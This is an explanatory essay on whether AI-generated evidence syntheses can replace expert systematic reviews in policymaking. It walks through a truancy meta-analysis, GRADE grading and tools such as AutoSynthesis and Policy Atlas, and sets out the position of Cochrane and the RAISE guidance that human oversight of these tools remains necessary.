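# Can machine summaries of research replace expert synthesis in public policy?

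## How research evidence reaches policymakers and how machines now summarise it

Evidence synthesis means drawing one conclusion from the many studies on a question (its evidence base). Governments use it to decide which treatments to fund or which school programmes to pay for. In an expert synthesis, specialists follow a stated method and sign the result. In a machine synthesis, an AI system draws the conclusion, with or without people checking it. Experts usually need a year or more, while an AI system can produce a similar-looking result within minutes, which has raised the question of whether governments still need the experts.

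An education ministry that wants to know which programmes get absent pupils back into class may have dozens of studies to consider. The Welsh Government has named attendance a priority, and researchers responded by reviewing 61 articles on randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the programme. They found small improvements, most consistently from mentoring and from work with parents, according to *How can we improve school attendance?* (2026), a news page of the Royal College of Psychiatrists.

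Those 61 articles come only from randomised trials in five countries, and the wider literature is much larger. For *Indicated Truancy Interventions*, Maynard, McCrea and colleagues (2012) searched for research published between 1990 and 2009 and got over 8,700 hits, including 391 studies of attendance programmes. An official who spent two hours on each of those studies would need about twenty working weeks, even after someone else had sifted the 8,700 hits. Reading them all would not settle the matter either, because the studies differ in design, in the pupils they follow and in how they define truancy. In practice, a busy official would read whichever studies were easiest to find. In *Starting a review*, a chapter of the handbook of the health-review network Cochrane, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) name bias as the main problem with choosing studies that way.

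Officials mostly read summaries of research. The most formal kind is the systematic review, in which researchers find, select, appraise and combine all relevant studies using rules set in advance.

### The steps of a systematic review

The 2012 truancy review is a good worked example because it was done by hand and documents nearly every step. It was published by the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social policy roughly what Cochrane does for health.

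A systematic review begins with a protocol, a document that sets out the question, the rules for including studies and the planned analysis. Lasserson and colleagues want it written before the team knows what the studies found, because a reviewer who knows the results can choose rules that favour certain results, even unintentionally. Health reviewers can lodge the protocol in PROSPERO, a free public register, which makes later changes visible. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* describes the register's design. In *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a 27-item checklist for reporting systematic reviews, Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) ask authors to explain any departure from the protocol.

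Maynard and colleagues then searched 18 databases using four groups of keywords: an outcome such as attendance, a word for a programme or its evaluation, the problem behaviour, and students or schools. A record had to match all four. They also wrote to truancy programmes, because studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and searching journals alone would make programmes look better than they are. The letters yielded little. Of 60 programmes on one register, ten replied and four sent reports, none of them usable. Readers still know that the team looked for unpublished studies. Reviewers record the date and the full search string for each database, so anyone with access can run the search again.

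Screening reduced the 8,700 hits to 28 studies. The team read 694 documents in full, of which 391 evaluated an attendance programme. Only 64 of those dealt with pupils who already had an attendance problem, as opposed to whole schools or pupils merely at risk. The team excluded some because they concerned children who stay at home from anxiety, which it treated as a separate problem. It excluded eight at a late stage because their reports lacked the numbers needed to calculate an effect. A flow diagram records the counts, and an appendix lists excluded studies with reasons. The record also shows that the first author did all the screening alone, which is a weakness because Lasserson and colleagues expect at least two people to work independently.

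In data extraction, reviewers copy the facts and figures they need from each study onto a standard form. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research that found mostly minor human errors in around 15% of extracted items. In the truancy review, a second person re-coded a random fifth of the studies, and the two coders disagreed on less than 10% of the critical fields.

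Reviewers then appraise bias, which means they judge how far a study's design could have distorted its results. In a trial, they check whether participants were really assigned to the programme at random, how many dropped out, and whether the researchers reported every outcome they measured. In the truancy research, 12 of the 28 studies had no comparison group and measured the same pupils before and after the programme. Pupils tend to enter a programme when their attendance is at its worst, so some of them would have improved anyway. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to publish a judgement on every included study, which lets sceptical readers see which results to discount.

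The meta-analysis turns the separate results into one estimate. One study reports days missed and another the percentage of classes attended, so reviewers first put them on a common scale. Maynard and colleagues used Hedges' *g* for the studies with a comparison group. It is the gap between the programme group's average and the comparison group's average, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. In the usual random-effects method, the pooled estimate is a weighted average:

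$$\hat{g}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

In the formula, $v_i$ is the sampling variance of study $i$, which is small for large studies, and $\tau^2$ is the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. When $\tau^2$ is large, large studies get only slightly more weight than small ones.

The five randomised trials gave 0.57, the 11 studies with a non-randomised comparison group gave 0.43, and the 12 before-and-after studies gave 0.95. The last figure was kept separate, partly because it does not mean the same thing as the other two. Including the before-and-after studies raises the crude average from 0.47, for the 16 studies with a comparison group, to about 0.68 for all 28.

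A pooled number can rest on good studies or on bad ones, so reviewers also grade the certainty of the evidence. The most widely used system is GRADE, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain in another chapter of the Cochrane handbook. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies normally starts at low. Reviewers then take off a level, or two for a very serious problem, on any of five grounds:

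- bias in the studies themselves
- results that conflict without explanation
- evidence that only indirectly fits the question
- imprecise estimates
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

Reviewers grade each outcome separately, so a single review can contain both strong and weak findings. In the chapter's example, on compression stockings for long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots gets a high grade, but the evidence that they reduce swelling gets a low one because the researchers had neither validated their swelling scale nor blinded the measurement. According to Cochrane training material (2021), a low grade means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. Careful people can grade the same evidence differently. Schünemann and colleagues accept that grading is a matter of judgement, so they require reviewers to document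 and justify every grade.

The last step is to write the conclusion. Maynard and colleagues concluded that the programmes added 4.69 days of attendance on average, but that absence stayed above acceptable levels in most studies. They found no type of programme clearly better than another, contrary to the popular advice to combine several approaches. They urged caution because there were few studies and the results varied widely. The published review lists its funders and each author's contribution.

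Systematic reviews are slow to produce. A timeline from Cochrane's fertility-regulation group allows up to six months for writing the protocol and up to eight for appraising and analysing the studies. The truancy team ran its search in March 2009 and published in July 2012. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003-2024)* (Li, Wu and Zhang, 2025) reports a median of 25.7 months between protocol and finished review at Cochrane, and 64.3% of the reviews it counted had never been updated. *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews* (Pan, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 40% of Campbell reviews took over two years from protocol to publication. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* gives a lower figure for medicine in general, 10 to 14 months, which fits earlier findings that Cochrane reviews take longer than others.

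Officials who cannot wait that long use shorter reviews. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, reviewed 72 studies of attendance programmes in a rapid evidence assessment, which Evidence for Learning shares with Australian schools in *Attendance interventions rapid evidence assessment*.

Scientific assessments rely far more on expert judgment than systematic reviews do. A systematic review answers one narrow question, while an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reports on climate science, covers a whole field, from ice sheets to crop yields, which is too broad for a single search string. Teams of authors decide which literature matters for each chapter, weigh kinds of evidence that no formula can average, and agree on wording for how confident they are. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, the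 authors answer in writing, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The resulting record is mostly an argument among named people, with few steps that an outsider could repeat.

### How a machine synthesis works

Most machine syntheses use a large language model, an AI system trained on text that generates text in reply to a prompt. Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis*, stress that such a model is designed to predict text, not to find and appraise all the evidence on a question. That is a fair description of the model alone, but developers now combine it with software that searches for evidence and sometimes runs the statistics, so what a product can do depends heavily on that software.

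The user types a question in ordinary language, such as "what works to reduce truancy?", and the software turns it into searches. Some searches match keywords. Others use a model to convert the query and each document into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. In *Critiquing and evaluating this new generation of LLM-based evidence synthesis tools*, a slide deck from University College London, Thomas counts it as an advantage that the searcher need not know every relevant term beforehand. For example, a search for "truancy" can find a study of "school non-attendance". But the software can find only documents in its index, so it will miss a study that sits behind a paywall or in a council report that nobody indexed.

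Many AI tools next rank the documents they have retrieved and keep only the top results, whereas a reviewer screening studies keeps every one that meets the rules, however obscure. Developers limit the number of results to control costs or because the model can take in only so much text at once. The software then feeds the chosen documents to the model, in full or only as abstracts, and the model generates an answer with citations attached to its sentences. The simplest tools do not appraise bias or calculate an average, so a phrase such as "studies generally find moderate improvements" describes the passages supplied without formally weighting the studies.

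Products differ in how much of this they do. A chatbot may write a few paragraphs from its training alone or after one quick search. A research agent searches, reads the results and searches again with better terms, and after several rounds returns a long report with references. Thomas warns that one such output looked like a research report but rested on an incomplete search, included no critical appraisal, and mixed primary studies with systematic reviews. Such mixing can count a trial twice, once on its own and again within a review that includes it. Thomas was writing while the field's joint guidance on AI was still a draft, and a ministry would have to check whether a current product still has these faults.

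A pipeline follows the steps of a systematic review. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) chains together AI components that write a protocol, search for papers, fetch full texts, judge eligibility and extract numbers. One component checks each extracted number against the article and removes any it cannot verify. Ordinary statistical code, not the language model, computes the pooled effect. The system logs its decisions, including a reason for each paper it rejects at the full-text stage.

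In their main test, the developers used the system to assess whether AI-written messages persuade people better than human-written ones. It retrieved 28 records, found 19 eligible on full reading, and based its estimate on eight studies. The system drops any paper whose full text it cannot obtain and records this in its log. To save money, the developers also capped the number of records from each source, though users can raise the cap. The log cannot list studies that the cap kept out.

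Commercial products do not always fit neatly into one type. The New Republic describes Elicit and SciSpace as tools that feel like chatbots but try to handle search, selection and synthesis. Nested Knowledge looks more like the specialised software reviewers already use.

### One claim, traced back

A hypothetical ministerial briefing includes the line "the programme cuts truancy by 10%" but, as is common, doesn't specify what the 10% is a share of. If pupils would otherwise miss 40 days of a 180-day school year, a relative cut of 10% means they miss 4 fewer days, while a cut of ten percentage points means they miss 18 fewer.

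An official can trace much more or much less of the evidence behind the line depending on whether the source is a review built like the truancy review or a typical chatbot answer.

| What the official wants to know | Systematic review | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as truancy | Inclusion rules, set out in the protocol | Whatever the cited paper meant by it |
| Where the search went, and when | Databases, search strings and dates | Often nothing, sometimes a list of websites |
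| Which studies dropped out, and why | Exclusion list with reasons | Nothing |
| What the programme group did better than | Stated rule for choosing comparison groups | The cited paper, if the figure comes from it |
| How many results became one number | Each study's result and the pooling method | Often no calculation exists |
| How firmly to believe it | Certainty grade, with the reason for each downgrade | The wording of the sentence |

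Some of the choices documented in a review are contestable. Where a study had several comparison groups, Maynard and colleagues used the one that received the least help, which tends to make programmes look more effective. A reader who dislikes that rule can at least find it, go back to the studies and redo the calculation. But the experts' record also has gaps. One person excluded roughly 8,000 search results based on a title or abstract, and the review gives only typical reasons, so nobody can now reconstruct why any particular one was excluded.

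With the chatbot, an official can usually trace a claim only as far as the cited paper. If the 10% is there but comes from one trial in one city, the citation supports the chatbot's sentence without settling the policy question, since five other trials may have found no effect. Asking again is a poor check. According to The New Republic, several studies have found that the same query, put at different times, can lead a tool to different studies and different results. A research agent would leave a longer bibliography and perhaps a list of its searches. A pipeline with full logs could fill most of the middle column, so it makes little sense to treat all machine synthesis as equally opaque.

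### What "replace" can mean

Farhad Shokraneh, who researches systematic reviews at Oxford and Bristol, answered "I hope so" when The New Republic asked whether AI tools would eventually replace him as a reviewer. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues write that full automation should not be the aim. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because people use "replace" to mean at least three things.

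In the narrowest sense, replacement means a machine taking over a single task from a person, and much of that has already happened. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines, in which 89% had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Some older tools only rank papers by likely relevance and leave each decision to the reviewer, while newer ones can make the decision themselves. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues see promise in automating procedural work such as screening, removing duplicates and structured extraction, but are more cautious about interpretation, such as turning findings into recommendations.

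AutoSynthesis can already, in a technical sense, produce a whole review, from the question to the finished report. Taherinezhad and colleagues nonetheless do not regard it as a replacement for expert reviewers, because framing the question, setting the inclusion rules and interpreting the result all require expertise. They think it most promising for updating existing reviews, where experts have already settled the method. Yet in their own tests, they let the system follow a protocol it had written itself. The division of labour they recommend is therefore advice to users, which the software does not enforce.

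The third meaning concerns the role of the expert body. An organisation like Cochrane keeps people with a financial stake in the answer off its author teams, involves patients and officials in choosing questions, and publishes under its own name. Lasserson and colleagues point out that systematic reviews inform decisions on drug licensing and insurance coverage, where the review process must be auditable and withstand legal examination. A machine could match the text of every Cochrane review without doing any of this. A ministry could hand the role over without deciding to, if its staff got used to asking a chatbot instead of commissioning reviews.

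## The case for machine synthesis

Supporters of machine synthesis argue mainly that policymakers seldom have a good expert review when they must decide. Governments make many decisions without commissioning any review, so an official who consults a chatbot may only be replacing a hunch. Few supporters think a machine's summary is better than a good expert review.

### What policymakers use now

Laura Gilbert, who used to direct the British government's Incubator for AI, makes this argument from experience. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) grants that at best a department spends months researching a policy, testing it against the evidence and consulting people who know the field. Other policies begin with a minister's confident view, which nobody in the room has the standing to correct. She writes that more than once she watched "four blokes from the same school" make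 policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning.

In one of Gilbert's examples, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff in England and Wales in April 2022 to stop calling prisoners "residents", and government sources said that soft language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert could find no polling on this. She did find sixty years of research on labelling, with mixed evidence on whether calling people criminals makes them so and stronger evidence that labels change how others treat them. She knows of no clean causal study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. She thinks a good process would have found this literature, weighed it, admitted its limits and reached a judgement in the open.

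A machine could probably find that literature in minutes and start weighing it. It's less clear that the ministry would have acted differently, since Gilbert herself says the word clashed with the political mood. The ministry went ahead with the probation reform, which she also criticises, over the objections of its own probation staff. Faster evidence helps officials who lack it, but does little to stop ministers who carry on despite warnings.

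Gilbert doesn't estimate how often policy gets made overnight, but others describe something similar. *Harder, better, faster, stronger?*, from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation (JRF), a British charity, quotes a complaint that government often acts with no analysis at all, or on numbers that bear no resemblance to published evidence. In *Better results for less money*, Moy writes that a new minister at the Department for Work and Pensions today relies on knowledge not so different from what William Beveridge had when he planned the British welfare state in the 1940s. Moy makes this complaint as head of the Campbell Collaboration, which produces expert syntheses and published the truancy review.

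Gilbert also doubts the experts themselves. According to *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026), she told a conference that expert decisions often rest on personal confidence instead of accuracy. She cited Philip Tetlock's study of forecasts by 284 political experts, who on average did little better than chance. But those experts were forecasting events from their own judgement, which the rules of a systematic review try to curb, so the study is better evidence against relying on a confident adviser than against expert synthesis.

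### Speed, coverage, updating and consistency

Moy argues that manual reviews are rarely used in public policy because they are slow. He cites expert estimates that AI could speed up the stages of a review by 30–90%. Actual savings depend on how much checking people do. In 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a government unit, had two researchers separately review how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity. Both had the same brief and inclusion criteria, but only one used AI tools. According to *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review*, a summary by DSIT, the science department that co-commissioned the test, the researcher with AI spent 56% less time analysing the studies but only 23% less time overall. The first AI draft read less fluently and needed more revision, and the tools made errors that someone had to catch.

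There was only one researcher on each side, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the two people. Today's models are much better than those of 2024, so the saving should now be larger, but if a review takes only minutes, nobody has checked it.

Coverage matters because the literature keeps growing. The New Republic describes a paradox in which more research on a topic makes it harder to say what the research as a whole implies. A machine can search foreign government reports alongside journals, which few busy officials would attempt. But a tool can search a large database without reading everything in it. In 2025, Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reported that a typical search with its own policy tool took in tens or hundreds of papers, and the developers were still planning searches that would take in thousands.

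The argument that AI can keep syntheses up to date is perhaps the best supported of the four. The New Republic recounts that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date by the time they were published. Moy wants "living" syntheses, in which AI tools spot new studies and quickly revise the conclusion. He wants people to use these tools "in combination with human experts". He also endorses a call by the Global Commission on Evidence for governments to fund 100 synthesis projects covering all of public policy.

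The HEDCO Institute, an education research centre at the University of Oregon, has partly automated screening for three living reviews. Its software scores each new record for relevance and processes over a third of them automatically. About another third go to one human screener, and the uncertain ones, with scores from 0.3 to 0.9, go to two. The institute saved an estimated four weeks in the first round of updates. It also values the software's consistency, because the software treats all high-scoring records alike, while a human screener's standards drift. This consistency comes from fixed thresholds, which also mean that the software will repeat its mistakes. A chatbot that finds different studies on different days doesn't have this consistency.

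### From the 2023 proposal to working tools

An early statement of the case appeared in *Nature* in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In *AI tools as science policy advisers?*, Tyler, Akerlof and colleagues (2023) proposed tools that would sift and summarise scientific evidence for policymakers. A summary by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where two of the authors worked, lists the tools' two tasks as evidence synthesis and drafting policy briefs. The article did not propose replacing human advisers, and its opening summary makes the tools' promise conditional on "appropriate safeguards and humans in the loop".

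Chris Tyler, a former science adviser to House of Commons committees, said in a 2024 interview for Copyright Clearance Center's *Government Policy, Science Research, and Machine Authors* that he expected AI to take over much of the "donkey work". Advisers would then have more time to meet politicians, write briefs for individuals and fit the synthesis to the question. On the same podcast, Rachel Martin of the publisher Elsevier described a trial of machine-written policy documents. Everyone said the documents read well, but readers also wanted a clear number they could trace to a study, which was much harder to supply.

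Several teams have since built parts of what Tyler and colleagues proposed. *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Lamond, Illescue and Pawelek, 2025) describes a prototype at Britain's Department for Business and Trade that searches for papers, suggests themes and a structure for the assessment, and returns a table of the papers most worth reading. One tester said it gave "a solid evidence base within minutes". That seems overstated, since people must still appraise the papers and draw the conclusion. *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing, covers a joint project on Elicit, which lets researchers control each step. The unit notes that studies have found Elicit useful as a second reviewer, but considers it unclear whether the tool can fully replace reviews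 led by people. Work on AI synthesis has also attracted funding, including £11.5 million for one project aimed at policymakers, according to edCentral's *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence*.

In *Knowledge Twins*, Geoff Mulgan (2026), a former chief executive of Nesta, goes further and proposes systems that combine research evidence with live data, foresight and practical know-how, and would develop over the next decade. He also writes that citizens expect to be able to examine a government's "homework", so a system that hid its reasoning would not meet his own standard.

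### Policy Atlas

Nesta's own tool, Policy Atlas, comes closest to the 2023 proposal. The idea came from a comparison of more than 30 policies for reducing obesity, which took a team of specialists two years. Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking* asks whether any policy team could produce something similar, on any subject, in a fraction of the time.

The user describes a policy problem, and a language model suggests narrower questions. The software then searches OpenAlex, an index of more than 400 million academic works, and Overton, which holds more than 20 million policy documents. It screens the results for relevance, extracts the interventions and their reported outcomes, groups similar interventions into themes and writes a summary with citations.

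It also scores the strength of the evidence. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* explains that the developers first asked a language model to award each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users couldn't tell where they came from. In the current version, the model only uses the title and abstract to sort documents into categories, such as expert opinion or systematic review. Fixed rules then give expert opinion one star and a systematic review five, and lower a causal study's score if its sample is small. Each theme gets the highest score among its documents, excluding any the model classified with too little confidence. The software then caps the score if, for example, the theme rests on a single study. Users can read the model's reason for each classification.

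This is much easier to inspect than a bare star rating, but it is a cruder measure than GRADE. The truancy review would start at five stars because it is a systematic review, even though it urged caution about its few studies and widely varying results. An abstract may not mention how many pupils dropped out of a trial. The best model also misclassified 21 of 90 documents that people had labelled, an accuracy of 76.7%. Some of those errors may be harmless, because Nesta gives certain neighbouring categories the same score. Nesta acknowledges that it gave up some precision to keep the scale simple, and that in a field such as adult social care, low-ranked qualitative research may be what the user needs.

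By September 2026, roughly 100 people in British government departments, including those for health, energy and culture, had piloted the tool, and it had handled more than 1,000 searches. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports 40 users in the health department and ten in the Cabinet Office. Interviewees most consistently wanted help at the start of a project, when officials tend to consider a narrow set of familiar options. A Treasury economist wanted a long list of policies tried abroad, and a former adviser to the prime minister wanted to check the balance of evidence before asking a department for detailed work.

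Users agreed less about how much detail they wanted. Analysts wanted to spend a couple of weeks studying the evidence. Others wanted quick answers, and they would be the least likely to notice a mistake. In Nesta's earlier interviews, a former special adviser wanted the answer "rather than having to open [the source]", and someone suggested running searches live in meetings to boost a minister's confidence.

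The pilots show demand but provide little evidence about accuracy. One health department researcher said that the tool had saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. Policy Atlas and Kanders conclude that the tool doesn't replace an analyst or a systematic review. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* likewise predicts that experts will always be needed to validate the results. Gilbert seems to take a similar position. Rutkowska's interview *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions* presents AI as a help to public servants, not as a replacement for the human element in government.

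### When a fast answer beats a better one

An example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed. A ministry must choose between two attendance programmes, one that yields one unit of benefit a month and one that yields nothing. With no synthesis, it picks the right programme 60% of the time. With a machine synthesis, available today, it is right 80% of the time. An expert review would raise that to 95% but would arrive sixteen months later. The ministry can switch programmes when the review arrives, but nobody discovers a wrong choice before then.

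If the policy runs for $T$ months, where $T$ is more than 16, the expected benefits are:

$$\text{machine only}=0.80\,T,\qquad \text{guess, then expert review}=0.60\times16+0.95\,(T-16)$$

| Expected benefit (invented numbers) | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesis | 7.2 | 14.4 | 36.0 |
| Machine synthesis only | 9.6 | 19.2 | 48.0 |
| Guess now, expert review later | 7.2 | 17.2 | 51.4 |
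| Machine synthesis now, expert review later | 9.6 | 20.4 | 54.6 |

Acting on the machine's answer alone does better than guessing until the expert review arrives if the policy runs for less than about 37 months. For any policy that outlasts the sixteen-month wait, the best option is to start with the machine's answer and then follow the review, as long as the review is worth its cost. If the ministry can't switch programmes later, it must either act on the machine's answer or run nothing until the review arrives. Acting now is then better for policies of up to about 101 months, or only 48 if the wrong programme does as much harm as the right one does good.

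The example leaves out quick reviews by people, which Nesta says can take a week. If a quick review also got the ministry to 80%, the machine would save the ministry only that week.

Unnoticed errors can reverse the result. Suppose officials who guess know they are guessing, so they watch the attendance figures and correct a wrong choice after a year, while officials with a machine synthesis trust it and never check the figures. Over 60 months, the guess now yields 55.2 and the machine synthesis still yields 48. The monitored guess does better than the unmonitored synthesis for any policy that lasts longer than two years. If officials monitored both, the synthesis would again do better, with 57.6. A machine synthesis can also do damage by making the expert review seem unnecessary. A ministry that cancels the review gets 48 over 60 months, less than the 51.4 it would have had by guessing and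 waiting for the review.

Suppose 100 local authorities face the same choice. If they guess independently, about 60 will be right. If they all rely on the same machine synthesis, there is an 80% chance that all 100 are right and a 20% chance that all 100 are wrong. The average is still higher, at 80. But if the synthesis is wrong, no authority runs the programme that works, so none can discover the mistake by seeing a neighbour succeed. Authorities that all follow one expert review run the same kind of risk, although with these numbers they would all be wrong only 5% of the time.

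## The case for keeping expert reviewers in charge

The main review organisations agree that reviews take too long and already let their authors use AI, but they don't accept it as a substitute for the reviewer. In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) set common terms for four of these organisations: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the Australian health-evidence organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and people must oversee it. Three of the four also helped run an awareness day in October 2026 with much the same message, according to Cochrane's *World Evidence-based Healthcare Day focuses on evidence and AI*.

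### What the organisations ask of authors and tool makers

The joint statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), guidance that more than 30 people from review organisations around the world helped write. Thomas (2025), in *Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE)*, recalls that RAISE began when people kept asking him and his colleagues which AI tool to use and they couldn't answer, because hardly anyone had tested the tools properly.

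Under the joint statement, authors are responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They name the tool and its version in the protocol and explain why they think it is sound enough for this review. In the finished review, they must declare any AI that made or suggested a judgement, for example on whether a study was eligible or how certain the evidence is. They don't have to declare help with spelling. Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the tool's outputs.

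The amount of human checking depends on the task. According to the RAISE table that Cochrane reproduces, a reviewer may use a search agent such as Elicit to get a first sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. If a chatbot drafts the protocol, a person has to read and correct the whole draft. For screening, data extraction and quality appraisal, reviewers should test the tool within the review itself, as Thomas and Hair explain in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Reviewers may then rely on the tool if it does about as well as people do.

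*Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* describes a case in which human oversight can be fairly light. Flemyng and Lenkewitz imagine a government that quickly needs a review of public health measures against the effects of climate change to inform national policy. They would let an AI tool screen titles and abstracts by itself if it performs well enough, flags disagreements and lets people audit every decision. But they admit that the field has not agreed on what "well enough" means. Two careful teams could therefore follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

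Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues also see cases where AI would improve on current practice. In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and an AI tool could act as a second screener. The truancy review had only one screener and might have benefited from such a tool. Cochrane's specialists in rapid reviews are more cautious, writing in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* that pressure for speed makes AI both especially appealing and potentially risky in such work. Governments commission many of their reviews under that pressure.

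The four organisations ask tool makers to publish how the tool works, how it performed in tests, and its known limits and biases. RAISE goes into more detail, and Cochrane quotes its demands that makers publish disappointing results as well as good ones, not sell a tool for reviews without robust evidence that it works, and not use "commercial confidentiality" as an excuse for unnecessary secrecy.

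A tool should also be tested on material it wasn't trained on. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% honestly. This problem is hard to rule out with large language models, because outsiders seldom know what text the models were trained on. If a model reproduces the conclusion of a published review, that review may have been in its training data.

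The organisations can't force companies to comply, but they can refuse to use a tool. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that reports of good performance rarely came with safeguards that a reader could verify, which suggests that many developers and researchers still fall short.

### The objections of Cochrane's editor-in-chief

Rupa Sarkar, who became Cochrane's editor-in-chief in March 2026 and previously founded and edited *The Lancet Digital Health*, is blunter than the joint statement. In *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, published in Nature, she writes that current tools are far from ready for mainstream use and that it is a mistake to assume machines can replace people on every methodological task.

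Her first objection is that framing the question, choosing relevant studies and interpreting the results take expert judgement, and the developers of AutoSynthesis largely agree. Sarkar adds that training data rarely capture the context for such decisions. The truancy review, for example, left out some studies of children who stay at home from anxiety, and a language model could easily write the same rule into a protocol. But a ministry mainly worried about anxious children would need someone to notice that the review no longer covered them.

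This seems a strong argument for involving a person who knows what the review is for, but it is weaker as a claim about what AI can't do. Sarkar doesn't test machine judgement against expert judgement, and models have improved so quickly that any limit on their judgement may not last. The person who catches the mistake could also be a policy official with no training in systematic reviews.

Sarkar also objects to who makes the tools. Private companies developed most of the tools Cochrane looked at, and few of the models are open source. Reviews of drugs and medical devices have to be independent of industry, but Sarkar says no one can check whether a closed tool disproportionately includes trials that favour one company. She doesn't report a case of this happening.

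An invented example shows how such a bias could escape notice. Ten trials of a drug are the same size. The five trials the manufacturer paid for each found an effect of 0.4, and the five independent trials each found 0.1, so the average is 0.25. One tool misses a trial from each group, and its average is still 0.25. Another tool misses two independent trials, and its average is 0.29. Both tools found eight of the ten trials, so a test that counted only the share of trials found would rate them equally.

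Sarkar probably goes too far in saying that nobody could examine this. A tester with a complete list of the trials could see which ones a tool missed and who had paid for them, without knowing how the tool worked. But somebody has to make that list by hand first, and the result may not hold for another drug or for the tool's next version. Open code wouldn't solve the problem entirely either, since people can't easily find a bias by inspecting the workings of a large language model.

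Sarkar's last objection is that the tools Cochrane has tried need long training periods, for both the software and its users, and that each review has so far taken longer with them than without. She gives no figures. But Noel-Storr, Thomas and Flemyng, in *Recommendations and guidance on responsible AI in evidence synthesis*, cite a study in which AI help with data extraction saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

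Both findings could be right. Saving 41 minutes per study would save about 19 hours on a review of 28 studies, but two and a half working days spent learning the tool would use up that gain. A team that used the same tool for its next five reviews should save time overall, unless the tool needed fresh training each time. Sarkar's objection therefore applies mostly to the present, and newer tools that need less preparation could remove it.

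### Independence and the AutoLit retraction

*Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI*, by Cochrane's chief executive (Soares-Weiser, 2026), emphasises trust. It argues that chatbots don't search systematically, sometimes invent facts and don't accurately convey how certain the information is. Cochrane reviews grade the certainty of their evidence and point out where evidence is missing, and Cochrane refuses commercial funding.

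Soares-Weiser is writing mainly about people who ask chatbots for health advice, so much of the criticism doesn't apply to a pipeline such as AutoSynthesis. The point about independence still applies, because a company can sell a well-built pipeline too. Soares-Weiser also cites a YouGov survey in which 31% of people, and 49% of regular users, trusted information from AI assistants, and takes this to mean that familiarity reduces doubt. It might equally mean that people who already trust the assistants use them more. In either case, a ministry can't use the survey to judge whether the assistants deserve that trust.

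Cochrane has struggled to apply its own rules on independence. In January 2025, one of its journals invited the company Nested Knowledge to submit an article about AutoLit, its AI tool for literature reviews. Chief executive Kevin Kallmes and five colleagues wrote the article, named their employer and noted that they held equity in the company. The journal published it that October and retracted it in June 2026, as Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* recounts. Cochrane had noticed that the article lacked a formal conflict-of-interest statement. When it asked for one, it realised that its policy barred employees of a product's maker from writing about that product.

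The retraction notice cites an editorial oversight, and Retraction Watch quotes a lawyer who called the affair a "huge embarrassment" for Cochrane. The authors had hidden nothing. Kallmes asked where the inventors of a tool should publish their methods, given that they often own them. The question is fair because, under RAISE, makers are supposed to report their evaluations in full, preferably in peer-reviewed journals. Cochrane's rule protects readers from sales pitches presented as methods papers, but it also excludes the people who know the tool best, although they can still publish elsewhere, as Kallmes plans to do.

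Meanwhile, Cochrane had chosen Nested Knowledge as one of two tools for CESAR, its own trial of AI in reviews. In a presentation on the trial, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He has no personal ties to the company. Disclosure seems to have been enough here, though it wasn't for the AutoLit article.

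Cochrane would have preferred open-source university tools, which are cheaper and easier to inspect. It received 48 proposals, but only one open-source tool reached the final seven, and that one couldn't extract data. Both tools it chose come from companies. If even Cochrane has to buy from private firms, a government department will struggle to avoid doing the same.

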